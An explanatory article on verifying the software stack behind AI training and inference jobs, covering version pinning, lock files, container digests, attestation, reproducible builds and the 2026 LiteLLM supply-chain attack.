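# Verifying the software stack that ran AI training and inference jobs

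## What has to be proved, and to whom

Training, which produces an AI model's parameters, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests, both depend on a set of programs called the software stack. A script describes the job, libraries carry out the arithmetic, an operating system manages the machine, and small built-in programs (firmware) start and control the chips. Verifying the stack means checking a claim about which software ran a particular job. The operator, who ran the job, makes the claim, and the verifier checks it.

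The verifier may be a customer with a contract, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers states that check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One subgoal is to confirm that trained models and their outputs were produced as the developer declared.

### One server and what runs on it

For example, an operator might have a single server, an NVIDIA DGX H100 with eight GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). The operator downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data). The operator then offers the fine-tuned model to customers through vLLM, an open-source inference engine that schedules requests and generates replies. vLLM builds on PyTorch, a general framework for neural networks, which in turn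 uses CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Some months later, a verifier asks what software ran on the server.

"vLLM, PyTorch and CUDA" is too vague an answer to check without version numbers. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* describes a container (a bundle of a program and the libraries it needs) with vLLM 0.24.0, Transformers 5.6.1 and a pre-release build of PyTorch 2.13. The container in NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02*, from earlier in 2026, has vLLM 0.15.1 and Transformers 4.57.5. Six packages have version numbers in both notes, and five of those numbers differ.

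A container also uses the operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on, so naming the container doesn't identify the kernel or anything below it. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists version numbers for more than two dozen parts, including power supplies and drives.

| Layer | In the example | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Job script and settings | Fine-tuning script, vLLM launch options | The operator's own, often private |
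| Python packages | Transformers 5.6.1 | Open |
| Inference engine and framework | vLLM 0.24.0, PyTorch 2.13 pre-release | Open |
| GPU libraries | FlashAttention, NCCL; CUDA's own libraries, such as cuBLAS | Mixed: the first two open, CUDA's mostly closed |
| GPU driver, user-space part | Libraries that connect programs to the driver | Closed |
| GPU driver, kernel part | NVIDIA kernel modules | Open or proprietary, at the operator's choice on this server |
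| Operating-system kernel | Linux | Open |
| Boot firmware | System BIOS 1.8.0 | Usually closed |
| Firmware of other parts | Management controller, network cards, drives | Usually closed |
| GPU firmware | Video BIOS 96.00.DA.00.0C | Closed |
| CPU microcode | Low-level instructions from the processor's maker | Closed |

NVIDIA ships its driver's kernel modules in two versions, only one of which has published source, though people often describe the driver as open source. Both versions use the same user-space code, which stayed closed when NVIDIA first published the modules' source, according to an FAQ that TechPowerUp (2022) reprinted. Hector Martin, a Linux developer whom PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* cites, complained at the time that most of the driver's functionality had moved into closed firmware.

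An operator can write all these versions down. Cisco's getting-started guide for another GPU server lists the exact kernel (6.8.0-136-generic), NVIDIA driver (580.173.02), CUDA toolkit (13.0.3) and even the firmware of the data drives. But an outsider can't tell from such a list whether those versions ran.

### Five links from source code to output

To turn the statement into evidence, the verifier has to connect human-readable source code to an output that somebody received. The connection has five links.

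1. Source to binary. The published source of vLLM 0.24.0 produced the executable files that the operator installed. NVIDIA's container holds the full vLLM source next to the pre-built program, but their sharing a package does not show that one came from the other.
2. Binaries to image. Those files, and no others, went into the system image, the complete set of software that the server starts from.
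3. Image to machine. This server started that image, on top of the firmware that the operator declared.
4. Machine to job. The fine-tuning run and the vLLM service ran on this server, with the declared script, data and parameters.
5. Job to output. The fine-tuned parameters, or the reply that a customer received, came out of that job.

Each later section examines one or more of these links. Strong evidence for one link does not make up for a gap in another. For example, an operator could prove that one server started the approved image but run the job on a different server.

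For inference, the link from job to output is the least developed. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a certificate that would establish this link. It would accompany every reply and bind the reply to its input, the model's parameters and the protected hardware configuration that produced it. No vendor sells this, and the paper rates it "Requires R&D".

All five links concern jobs that the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing, such as jobs run in hidden data centres, as a separate problem with separate methods.

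### Digests, Merkle trees and signatures

Most methods for testing the links rely on a few cryptographic tools. Suppose the operator's claim covers four files: the fine-tuning script (A), the list of package versions (B), the original model parameters (C) and the vLLM settings (D).

A hash function, written H, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit digests. Some different files must share a digest, since there are more files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. A generic search would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. If finding a pair were practical, a dishonest operator could prepare two versions of a script in advance with the same digest, then show one and run the other.

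A Merkle tree combines many digests into one. The operator hashes each file, joins the digests in pairs, and hashes again (the sign ‖ means "joined end to end"):

- h<sub>AB</sub> = H(H(A) ‖ H(B))
- h<sub>CD</sub> = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))
- root = H(h<sub>AB</sub> ‖ h<sub>CD</sub>)

The operator gives the verifier only the root. If the verifier later asks for the vLLM settings, the operator sends file D together with two digests, H(C) and h<sub>AB</sub>. The verifier hashes D, combines the result with the two digests to recompute the root, and compares it with the root it already has. A match shows that D was among the original four files, without revealing the script or the parameters. Even a tree over a million files needs only about twenty digests per check.

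A digital signature ties the root to a party. The operator signs the root with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key so that anyone can check the signature. This works only if an attacker cannot find hash collisions or forge signatures, which *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for proving how a training run went, also assumes. A valid signature on the root shows who committed to the four files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that any of them ran.

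### Evidence from the machine

An operator who controls the operating system can make it report any version. For example, the command `modinfo` on a Linux server normally displays the licence of the installed NVIDIA module, but a doctored system could display a false one. Verifiers therefore want evidence the operator's software cannot fabricate.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the usual source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as an isolation boundary that the hardware enforces. A TEE can contain a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host system can neither read nor alter. At launch, the hardware signs a measurement, a digest of the software it has loaded. Support for servers like the one in the example is recent. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still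 reported that GPU TEEs could not handle jobs across several GPUs. The August benchmarking paper covers multi-GPU servers of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, which also encrypt the links between GPUs.

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard names for the parties. The attester, here the server, produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state, including measurements. The verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party, such as a customer deciding whether to send confidential records to the service, acts on the verifier's result. One party can hold several roles, and an auditor is often both verifier and relying party.

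To appraise evidence, the verifier needs reference values and endorsements from other sources. Reference values are the measurements the verifier should see if the claimed software is running, and they usually come from whoever built that software. An endorsement is a signed statement, typically from the hardware's manufacturer, that the attester can measure and sign correctly. The section on attestation below describes the procedure itself.

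The operator makes the claim, and the server, as the attester, produces the evidence for it. These roles are separate even when the operator owns the server, because the evidence has value only to the extent that the operator cannot get the server to sign something false. The trusted computing base is everything that must work as promised to prevent that. The FOSDEM talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* describes it as a stack that runs from the processor and its microcode up through firmware, bootloader and kernel to ordinary programs. The talk also covers who is in it, since every layer has a supplier.

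### Four things a verifier may fear

How much evidence is enough depends on what the verifier suspects.

In the mildest case, the operator honestly believes that release 26.07 was running, but one server never got the update. This can affect results. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that major updates to the GPU libraries shifted the internal values of language models by 1 to 5 percent, while minor firmware differences did not change them. Accurate automatic records are enough in this case, since nobody is trying to falsify them.

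When a supplier is compromised, the software is malicious even though the operator is honest and the evidence is genuine. FOSDEM's speakers point out that a vendor can deliver a harmful binary together with its matching reference value, so the check passes. Better hardware does not help against this. The verifier has to check that the binary was built from its stated source. The main tool for this is reproducible builds, which let outsiders repeat the compilation and compare the output.

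A dishonest remote operator rents the server in somebody else's data centre. *Training Witnesses* assumes roughly this kind of attacker, with full user-level control of the training script, data, memory and storage. Such an operator can rewrite ordinary logs, so they are worthless as evidence. Signatures from the hardware are still usable as evidence, provided the operator cannot extract the signing keys and the data centre's owner does not help the operator.

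The hardest case is a dishonest operator who owns the machine and can open it, probe it and replace its parts. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust only devices on its own premises. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which keys inside the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs the code and data loaded later. According to the paper, such schemes could be deployed fairly quickly but are probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. The large AI developers that run their own data centres are such actors, so this case matters most for regulation and treaties.

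Some researchers respond by not relying on the machine at all. *OVIG* (2026), a method for auditing training, assumes that the provider controls the hardware, the data and the production of evidence. The provider must commit to its evidence before it can know which parts the auditor will examine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of the alternatives to trusted hardware. Repeating the job at several providers works only if at least one of them is honest, and fingerprints of a model's internal values give only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proofs avoid both limitations but require a lot of computation.

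### The operator who cheats only when it is safe

Dishonest operators also differ in how much they mind being caught. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced the covert adversary, a party that will cheat if it can but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats, whom exposure would harm. A protocol has deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and at most 1, if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This probability applies only to attempts to cheat, so an operator who behaves honestly 99 times in 100 gives the verifier only one chance to catch it.

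The detection rate ε need not be close to 1 to deter cheating. Let G be what the operator gains from undetected cheating and L what it loses when caught. Cheating benefits the operator on average only if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, that is, if ε is below G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, a detection rate just above 10 percent removes the incentive. Spot checks can reach such rates by rechecking only a small share of jobs. If rechecks never miss a false job, a verifier who rechecks a random 5 percent of jobs has a 5 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one job, and about a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies sixty.

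That proviso depends on the software stack. Cankaya applies the covert adversary to AI and notes that auditors who accept approximate matches between outputs give operators room to hide an altered inference engine or extra requests in a batch. The prospect of a mismatch does little to deter an operator who can blame it on rounding error. The model is also limited by its assumption that exposure hurts. An operator who needs to succeed only once, such as a state racing for a military advantage, may accept near-certain discovery afterwards.

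### What knowing the software leaves open

Even if all five links hold and the verifier knows exactly which software produced a reply, that software may still be flawed. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) states that attestation cannot detect vulnerabilities or backdoors inside the components it measures. If vLLM 0.24.0 was released with a flaw, the expected digest was computed from the flawed file, so the digests will match. Finding the flaw takes code review and testing, and a verified version number only identifies which code to review. Baker and colleagues similarly caution that an operator can demonstrably satisfy a technical requirement that does little for the policy behind it.

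## Recording and fixing every version

A record of the software stack helps a verifier only if it identifies exactly one set of files. Most of the usual ways of recording a version don't, because they describe what an installer should look for when it runs, and the result can change from day to day.

### Ranges, exact versions, tags and digests

Suppose a setup file contains the version range `litellm>=1.80`, which asks for LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs one interface to many companies' models. An installer that read the file on 23 March 2026 would have fetched release 1.82.6. Late the next morning, UTC, it would have read the same unchanged file and fetched 1.82.8, which contained malware.

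Pinning an exact version, such as `litellm==1.82.6`, is much safer but can still install different bytes at different times. A release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python packages, usually has a source archive and one or more wheels, which are ready-to-install archives for particular processors and Python versions. If a release has no wheel for Python 3.14, the installer downloads the source and builds the package itself. If the maintainers later upload a 3.14 wheel under the same version number, the installer uses that instead.

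PyPI has narrowed this gap. It doesn't let anyone delete a file and upload another under the same name, a rule announced in Stufft's *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* (2015). Since July 2026 it has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The new rule affects few projects. Of the top 15,000 packages, only 56 had added a Python 3.14 wheel to a release more than 14 days old. But PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because no standard defines a closed release and files can still be added during the first two weeks. Other package indexes may have looser rules. *Repeatable Installs*, part of the manual for pip, Python's standard installer, cautions that pinning by version alone means trusting the sources of the files.

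A container tag is a label that a publisher attaches to an image and can later move to another one. Docker's *Building best practices* gives the example of `alpine:3.21`, a tag for a small Linux image, which might point to version 3.21.1 at first and to 3.21.4 three months later. Docker considers this good practice because users get fixes whenever they rebuild, but it leaves them with no record of which image they had.

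A digest removes the ambiguity because a reference such as `alpine:3.21@sha256:a8560b36…` (shortened here) points to the same image even after the publisher moves the tag. According to Docker, a tag that covers several processor types points to an index, which lists a separate image digest for each type. The index's digest fixes every image on the list but doesn't identify the one that ran, so the operator should record the digest of the image for the server's processor type.

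Pinning by digest means that somebody has to look up each new digest and that the operator no longer gets security fixes automatically. A careful operator will still update its pins regularly, so a verifier should expect a series of dated records, one for each period.

### A lock file for the example server

A lock file lists every package in an installation with its exact version and digest. Suppose the operator builds its own Python environment instead of using NVIDIA's container, and requests only one package, `vllm==0.24.0`. vLLM depends on Transformers and PyTorch, among others. Transformers depends on Tokenizers, a package that splits text into the units a model processes. Tokenizers is a transitive dependency, which means it is installed because another package requires it, and the operator may never have heard of it.

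A tool such as `uv lock` follows these requirements until none is left over, chooses compatible versions, and writes them down. An abridged result might look like this, with invented digests:

```toml
lock-version = '1.0'
environments = ["sys_platform == 'linux'"]

[[packages]]
name = 'vllm'
version = '0.24.0'
[[packages.wheels]]
name = 'vllm-0.24.0-…-x86_64.whl'
hashes = {sha256 = '3f9a…'}

[[packages]]
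name = 'transformers'
version = '5.6.1'
[[packages.wheels]]
name = 'transformers-5.6.1-py3-none-any.whl'
hashes = {sha256 = 'c07e…'}

[[packages]]
name = 'tokenizers'
version = '…'
[[packages.wheels]]
name = 'tokenizers-…-x86_64.whl'
hashes = {sha256 = '81d4…'}
```

*PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed the `pylock.toml` format as a common standard for lock files, and the standard became final in 2025. The sample in Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support* gives each wheel's size, upload time and download address, and covers Windows, Linux and macOS in one file. Such a lock file describes several possible installations, so the verifier also needs to know the platform.

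The installer has to enforce the digests. By default, pip doesn't check for remote tampering, according to pip's *Secure installs*. With the option `--require-hashes`, pip hashes each download and stops if a digest is missing or wrong. This option uses the older `requirements.txt` format, which can hold the same versions and digests. The check applies to every package, so an operator who supplies a digest for vLLM must also supply one for Tokenizers. A further option, `--only-binary :all:`, blocks source archives, because a source archive's digest fixes only the source code, and the installed files also depend on the machine's compiler.

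Many teams instead save the output of `pip freeze`, which lists packages and versions without digests. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published after the LiteLLM attack, warns that this output isn't a lock file.

In the Merkle tree example earlier, file B was the list of package versions. If B is a lock file with digests, the operator commits to every byte of every listed wheel by signing the root. The verifier can then download the public wheels, hash them and compare the results without the operator's help. If B is only the output of `pip freeze`, the signature commits the operator to much less. Even a lock file with digests describes only the archives that the installer should have fetched, and somebody may have changed the files after installation.

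### How long a full list can become

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a stack of 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to monitoring. They used a language model to generate candidate projects for each role in the system, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They fixed each project at a released version and used its usual package manager to find its dependencies.

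The 48 projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolved to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects, which operators chose directly, contained 82.6 million lines of code. The packages that came with them contained another 309 million, nearly four times as many, bringing the total to about 392 million.

A server that only fine-tunes and serves one model needs far fewer packages, since the 48 projects include message brokers, workflow schedulers and other tools it would never run. In other respects the count is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus counted only direct dependencies for C and C++ components and left out whatever a program loads at run time, such as the GPU driver. A stack of this size is still easy to record, but its 392 million lines of code are hard to review, even with a lock file.

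Package lock files also leave out the model. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained with. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no package manager records or enforces that pairing. They also note that a model stored at lower numerical precision can behave differently under the same name, so a model name is about as reliable as a container tag. The operator in the example should therefore record separate digests for the base parameters, any adapter, and the tokenizer files.

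### What a container digest misses

If the operator does use NVIDIA's container, one digest fixes the version of everything inside the image, including the system libraries that a Python lock file omits. But the job also depends on things outside the image. In the table, "GPU kernel" means a small program that runs on the GPU, not the operating-system kernel.

| Outside the container digest | How the gap shows | What to record as well |
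|---|---|---|
| Host's operating-system kernel | `uname -r` gives different answers in identical containers on two servers | Kernel release and the digest of its file |
| GPU driver, kernel part | `nvidia-smi` displays a new driver version after a host update, while the image digest stays the same | Driver version and module digests |
| Driver libraries mounted from the host | `libcuda.so` in the running container comes from the host and can differ between servers | Digest of every mounted file |
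| Firmware | Version numbers change after maintenance, with no change in the container | Firmware version of each part |
| GPU kernels compiled or tuned at run time | New files appear in a cache, and two servers may choose different kernels for one operation | Digests of the cached files, and the tuning choices |
| Remote model code | Python files from the model's online repository appear in the download cache | Exact commit of that repository |
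| Plug-ins added after the build | vLLM loads an extra package at start-up that is absent from the image | Package list from the running container |
| Environment variables and launch options | The same image behaves differently after a restart; `docker inspect` displays the settings | All variables and options |

The driver libraries, which are the closed user-space libraries in the earlier table of layers, normally have to match the driver on the host. They are therefore kept outside the image, and NVIDIA's container tools mount the host's copies when the container starts. As a result, the container digest doesn't cover them, even though programs inside the container use them constantly.

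Two identical servers can end up running different GPU kernels even if an honest operator changes nothing. Some libraries compile several variants of a kernel on first use, time them and keep the fastest, and the timings vary. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an inference engine's choice of kernels can alter numerical results even when the model is the same, which matters for later recomputation.

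Remote model code can change what runs inside a pinned container. Some models include their own Python files, which Transformers will run if the operator sets `trust_remote_code`. Unless the operator also fixes the commit, the loader can fetch whatever the repository holds that day. Model files can carry executable code in other ways too. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2024 disclosure of roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public host for open-weight models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

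A dishonest operator might find environment variables the most convenient way to tamper with the software. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` makes the system load a chosen library ahead of the others. An operator can mount such a library from the host and use it to replace functions inside vLLM's process, and the image would still match its digest.

### Bills of materials

An operator can describe all of this in one document, called a bill of materials. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. For ordinary software, both can hold each component's name, version, supplier, licence, digest and dependencies. A bill of materials is meant for auditors and customers, and can cover much more than a lock file, which contains what an installer needs.

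Both formats now have fields for AI. CycloneDX treats a machine-learning model as a type of component and lets the writer attach a model card, which describes the model's task, architecture, datasets, measured performance and limitations. SPDX 3.0 has one profile for AI models and another for datasets. The AI profile includes fields for hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), energy use and safety risks, and the dataset profile covers how the data was collected and its known biases. SPDX can also link a model to the datasets behind it. The digests matter most for checking a software stack, but both formats make them optional, so a valid bill of materials can contain nothing more exact than version numbers.

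*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organisations use the AI versions so far. It attributes this to immature tools, the work of keeping the lists up to date, and competing standards.

A bill of materials written by the operator is only a claim, even if it is detailed and signed. An operator could write a flawless one for vLLM 0.24.0 and run a modified build. Vandendriessche and colleagues make the same objection to model cards, which they call "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence". Generating the list automatically doesn't necessarily help. ALOHA, a tool they describe, builds bills of materials from the information uploaded with Hugging Face models, so its output is only as accurate as that information. In their own system, the training platform writes and signs the record instead of the model's creator.

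The operator's list is still worth demanding. If the operator has signed a digest for every component and other evidence later shows that the job used a different file, the verifier can prove that the list was false. An operator who declared only "a recent version of vLLM" could explain away almost any discrepancy.

### What pinning did in the LiteLLM compromise

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 followed an attack on Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner, which LiteLLM's release process used. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), on 19 March attackers with stolen credentials moved 76 of the 77 version tags of a Trivy component to malicious code (another passage of the post gives 75). They copied the original commits' authors, dates and messages, so the history looked normal at a glance.

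Many projects had "pinned" that component by its version tag, and their automated processes ran the malicious code without any visible version change. GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges next to the poisoned tags. Aqua Security now tells users to pin the full commit hash, which is a digest. Container users faced a similar risk. Robert (2026), citing security firms, reports that Trivy's `latest` tag on Docker Hub led to a compromised image on 22 March.

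On 24 March two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces them to the Trivy incident, though it says the investigation is continuing. The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company discovered the malware when a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. The package had arrived as a transitive dependency of a code-editor plug-in.

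LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably better because it ran the servers and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. It compared that number with normal traffic of around 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs had no version pin. The estimate is rough because it assumes that traffic that morning was normal.

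Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 or earlier kept getting the clean package, and users of its official container were safe because the container's build pins its dependencies. Pinning an exact version was enough because nobody can replace an existing file on PyPI, but pinning a Trivy tag wasn't, because an attacker with the right credentials could move the tag.

But a pin can also lock in a bad release. If a developer had run `uv lock` at 11:00 UTC that morning, the lock file would contain version 1.82.8 and its correct SHA-256 digest. Any later installation from a local cache or a company mirror would pass the digest check and install the malware, even after PyPI had removed it. FutureSearch therefore told affected users to clear their package caches.

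One partial remedy is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. It would have skipped both malicious versions. But it also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware before the waiting period ends, as FutureSearch did here.

Recorded digests are also useful after an attack. LiteLLM published SHA-256 digests for 20 PyPI releases that it had audited and found clean. An operator that recorded the digest of the release each job used can compare its old jobs against this list, which it couldn't do if it had written down only "LiteLLM, latest version".

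To audit those releases, LiteLLM compared each package's contents with the matching commit in its source repository. A similar check would have exposed the problem on 24 March, since FutureSearch found no GitHub tag or release for 1.82.8. Both accounts suggest that the attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. Cesarano and Monperrus instead describe a compromised build system that produced the malicious release itself. In that case, a valid signature from the build system would not have protected users. Comparing a package with its source is fairly simple when the package is mostly readable Python, but vLLM's wheels also contain compiled GPU code, which a verifier has to rebuild from source to make the comparison.

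## Rebuilding the software from its source

A verifier who recompiles vLLM from its published source can expect to get the same file only if the build is reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates much of the work on this subject, says in its *Definitions* that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce the same output files, bit for bit. A program's authors or distributors decide which output files must match and which features of the environment must be the same.

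### How to run a rebuild

Suppose the verifier wants to check the vLLM wheel in the operator's lock file. The procedure is:

1. Fix the source by its full commit hash.
2. Fix the tools and the environment, which include the compiler, the linker, every library, the build options and the environment variables. A container image with a known digest can hold most of them.
3. Build the wheel on two machines that different people control. One of the two builds can be the publisher's original.
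4. Hash both wheels and compare the digests.
5. If the digests differ, find out which bytes differ and why.

On each machine, the build itself comes down to a few commands (the commit hash here is invented):

```sh
git checkout 4c1f…
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --format=%ct)
python -m build --wheel --no-isolation
sha256sum dist/*.whl
```

The second line sets a fixed date for the build. The option `--no-isolation` stops Python's build tool from downloading copies of its own dependencies, which might be newer than the ones in the container.

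A commit hash is safer than a source archive because an archive can differ from the repository. In 2024 an attacker hid a malicious file in a release archive of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable builds*, 2025). The file wasn't in the repository. Anyone who rebuilt XZ from that archive would have reproduced the malicious program, with matching digests.

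If the environment isn't fixed, the build may not finish. In September 2025, a developer of Debian, a Linux distribution, recompiled every package in its development branch with the then-current libraries, and PyTorch 2.6.0 failed to build. The bug report, Debian's *pytorch* (2025), shows that the compiler found no matching function for a call to Gloo, a communication library. Gloo had probably changed since the last successful build.

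Debian avoids this problem in its official checks by having its servers write a `.buildinfo` file, which describes the build environment, whenever they compile a package. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) explains how a rebuilder uses that file to restore the environment, compiles the package again and compares the result with the one Debian distributes.

### Why honest builds differ

Two honest people can compile the same source and get different files, because compilers and packaging tools often copy details of the machine or the build time into their output.

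| Cause | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A wheel is a ZIP archive, which stores a modification time for each file | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| Build path | Debugging information contains `/home/anna/vllm` | Build in the same directory everywhere, or tell the compiler to replace the path |
| File order | The linker receives files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the list first |
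| Parallelism | Tasks that run at once get numbers in the order they happen to finish | Number them by name, or run that step alone |
| Randomness | Python changes the order of items in a set from run to run | Fix the seed, here with `PYTHONHASHSEED` |
| Processor detection | A script optimises the program for the machine it runs on | Name the target processor, and for GPU code the target GPUs |
| Language and time zone | Sorting rules or printed dates vary by country | Use one neutral setting everywhere |
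| Signatures inside the output | A firmware image contains a signed bootloader | Sign at the very end where possible |

`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is an environment variable that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it write this date into their output instead of the current time. Developers usually set it to the date of the last commit, so everyone who rebuilds the software gets the same value.

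Levsen lists timestamps first among the causes of unreproducible builds, followed by build paths. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) attributed only about 15 percent of failures in the Nix package collection to build dates. The two accounts are compatible because Nix sets `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` by default, which already removes the easy cases. The other causes are varied, and Reproducible Builds has catalogued 431 distinct kinds of issue for Debian packages alone.

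Signatures are harder to deal with than the other causes of differences between builds. Many signing methods need a fresh random number for each signature, and a predictable number could reveal the private key. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that a signature made early in a build also changes every file that later contains it.

To find where two builds differ, developers use diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files layer by layer and compares their contents in readable form. For two wheels, it would open the archives, find the library that differs and display the instructions that don't match. It can't identify the cause of the mismatch, and it can be slow on large files.

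In 2021, two separate groups of build servers at Guix, another Linux distribution, produced different copies of PyTorch 1.9.0. Courtès (2021), in *python-pytorch is not reproducible*, traced the mismatch to a single 165 MiB library. Diffoscope took too long on it, so he extracted the readable text from both copies and compared that. Both contained the same functions, but with different numbers in their names. A code generator for NNPACK, a small neural-network library that PyTorch includes, had created the names. Courtès suspected that several copies of the generator ran in parallel and that the numbering depended on timing.

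That difference was probably harmless, but a verifier couldn't have known that from the digests alone. A build that never matches also lets a dishonest operator blame any mismatch on a timestamp, much as they could blame rounding error when a verifier compares outputs. If a build normally matches, a mismatch is much stronger evidence of tampering.

### How much software passes the test

Published reproducibility rates vary partly because they count different things. Debian's older test is a stress test in which servers compile each package twice under deliberately different conditions, and Reproducible Builds publishes the results. The newer test, at reproduce.debian.net, restores the recorded environment and tries to recreate the file that Debian distributes. A verifier needs to know whether anyone can reproduce the binaries that were run, which is closer to what the newer test checks. Gevers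 (2026), in *bits from the release team*, concedes that some people call that test easy, but he argues that it checks what users want to know about the binaries they run.

Malka and colleagues rebuilt the packages in 17 snapshots of Nixpkgs, the Nix package collection, dated 2017 to 2023, and compared the results with the originals in Nix's public store. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) extended the work to 29 snapshots from 2015 to 2024. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) covers apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android software, and samples only app versions that were reproducible when they were released.

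| Collection | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, May 2026 | Packages for ordinary 64-bit PC processors, rebuilt in the recorded environment | 97.2% identical |
| Debian's current stable release, May 2026 | Same | 95.6% identical |
| Security updates to that stable release, May 2026 | Same | 82.7% identical |
| Debian's next release, stress test | Packages built twice under different conditions | 95.4% identical, 3.3% different, 0.9% failed to build |
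| Nixpkgs, 2017–2023 | 709,816 package builds | 69–91% identical, depending on the snapshot |
| Nixpkgs, 2015–2024 | 1,321,000 package builds | Up to 93% identical, in 2024 |
| F-Droid, 2018–2026 | 18,904 once-reproducible app versions | 83.7% could still be built |

The best Debian figure overstates how much of the software on a typical server can be reproduced, since such a server would run the stable release with its security updates. The rate for those updates is low, but it is based on fewer than a hundred packages, so a few fixes could change it considerably. The rates for the next release should rise because, according to Gevers, Debian's software has since 9 May 2026 blocked new packages that nobody can reproduce from entering that release, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions.

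Even a high reproducibility rate leaves gaps in a whole system. If each of 100 packages had an independent 97 percent chance of matching when rebuilt, all of them would match only about 5 percent of the time. Levsen's example of a complete Debian system has 2,268 packages, 60 of which aren't reproducible, and an attacker needs only one of those. A verifier should therefore ask for a list of the packages that failed, as well as the percentage, and check whether any of them can affect the job.

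The Nix figures also depend on compiled inputs, because Malka and colleagues tested each package separately, using a compiler and libraries downloaded in compiled form from Nix's store. A match shows that the package follows from its source and those inputs. If the inputs pass the same test, and their inputs do too, the verifier can join the results into a chain, but one unreproducible library breaks the chain for every package built with it.

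Builds also become harder to repeat as they age. Of the F-Droid versions that could still be built, 94 percent came out identical, according to the summary of the study in Reproducible Builds (2026). Because other versions no longer built at all, a verifier could still confirm only about 79 percent of those that had once passed. Missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failures to build. In Nixpkgs, where the store had kept the sources and dependencies, more than 99 percent of old packages still built. An operator who may have to answer questions about a job next year should therefore archive everything that went into the build, including the compiler.

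### PyTorch and vLLM

There is little evidence on whether AI software can be rebuilt reproducibly. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* test page lists Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 as reproducible on 15 March 2025, and its *pytorch-scatter* page lists an add-on as reproducible in November 2025. PyTorch's size and complexity evidently don't prevent a reproducible build. But Debian compiles this package itself, for CPUs and without CUDA, so the result doesn't apply to the GPU version on the example server.

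Published rebuild results are hard to find for vLLM, the official PyTorch wheels with CUDA, and NVIDIA's container. A verifier would have to try rebuilding them, perhaps starting from the vLLM source that NVIDIA includes in the container. The rebuilt software may well differ from the distributed version in ways that take weeks to explain.

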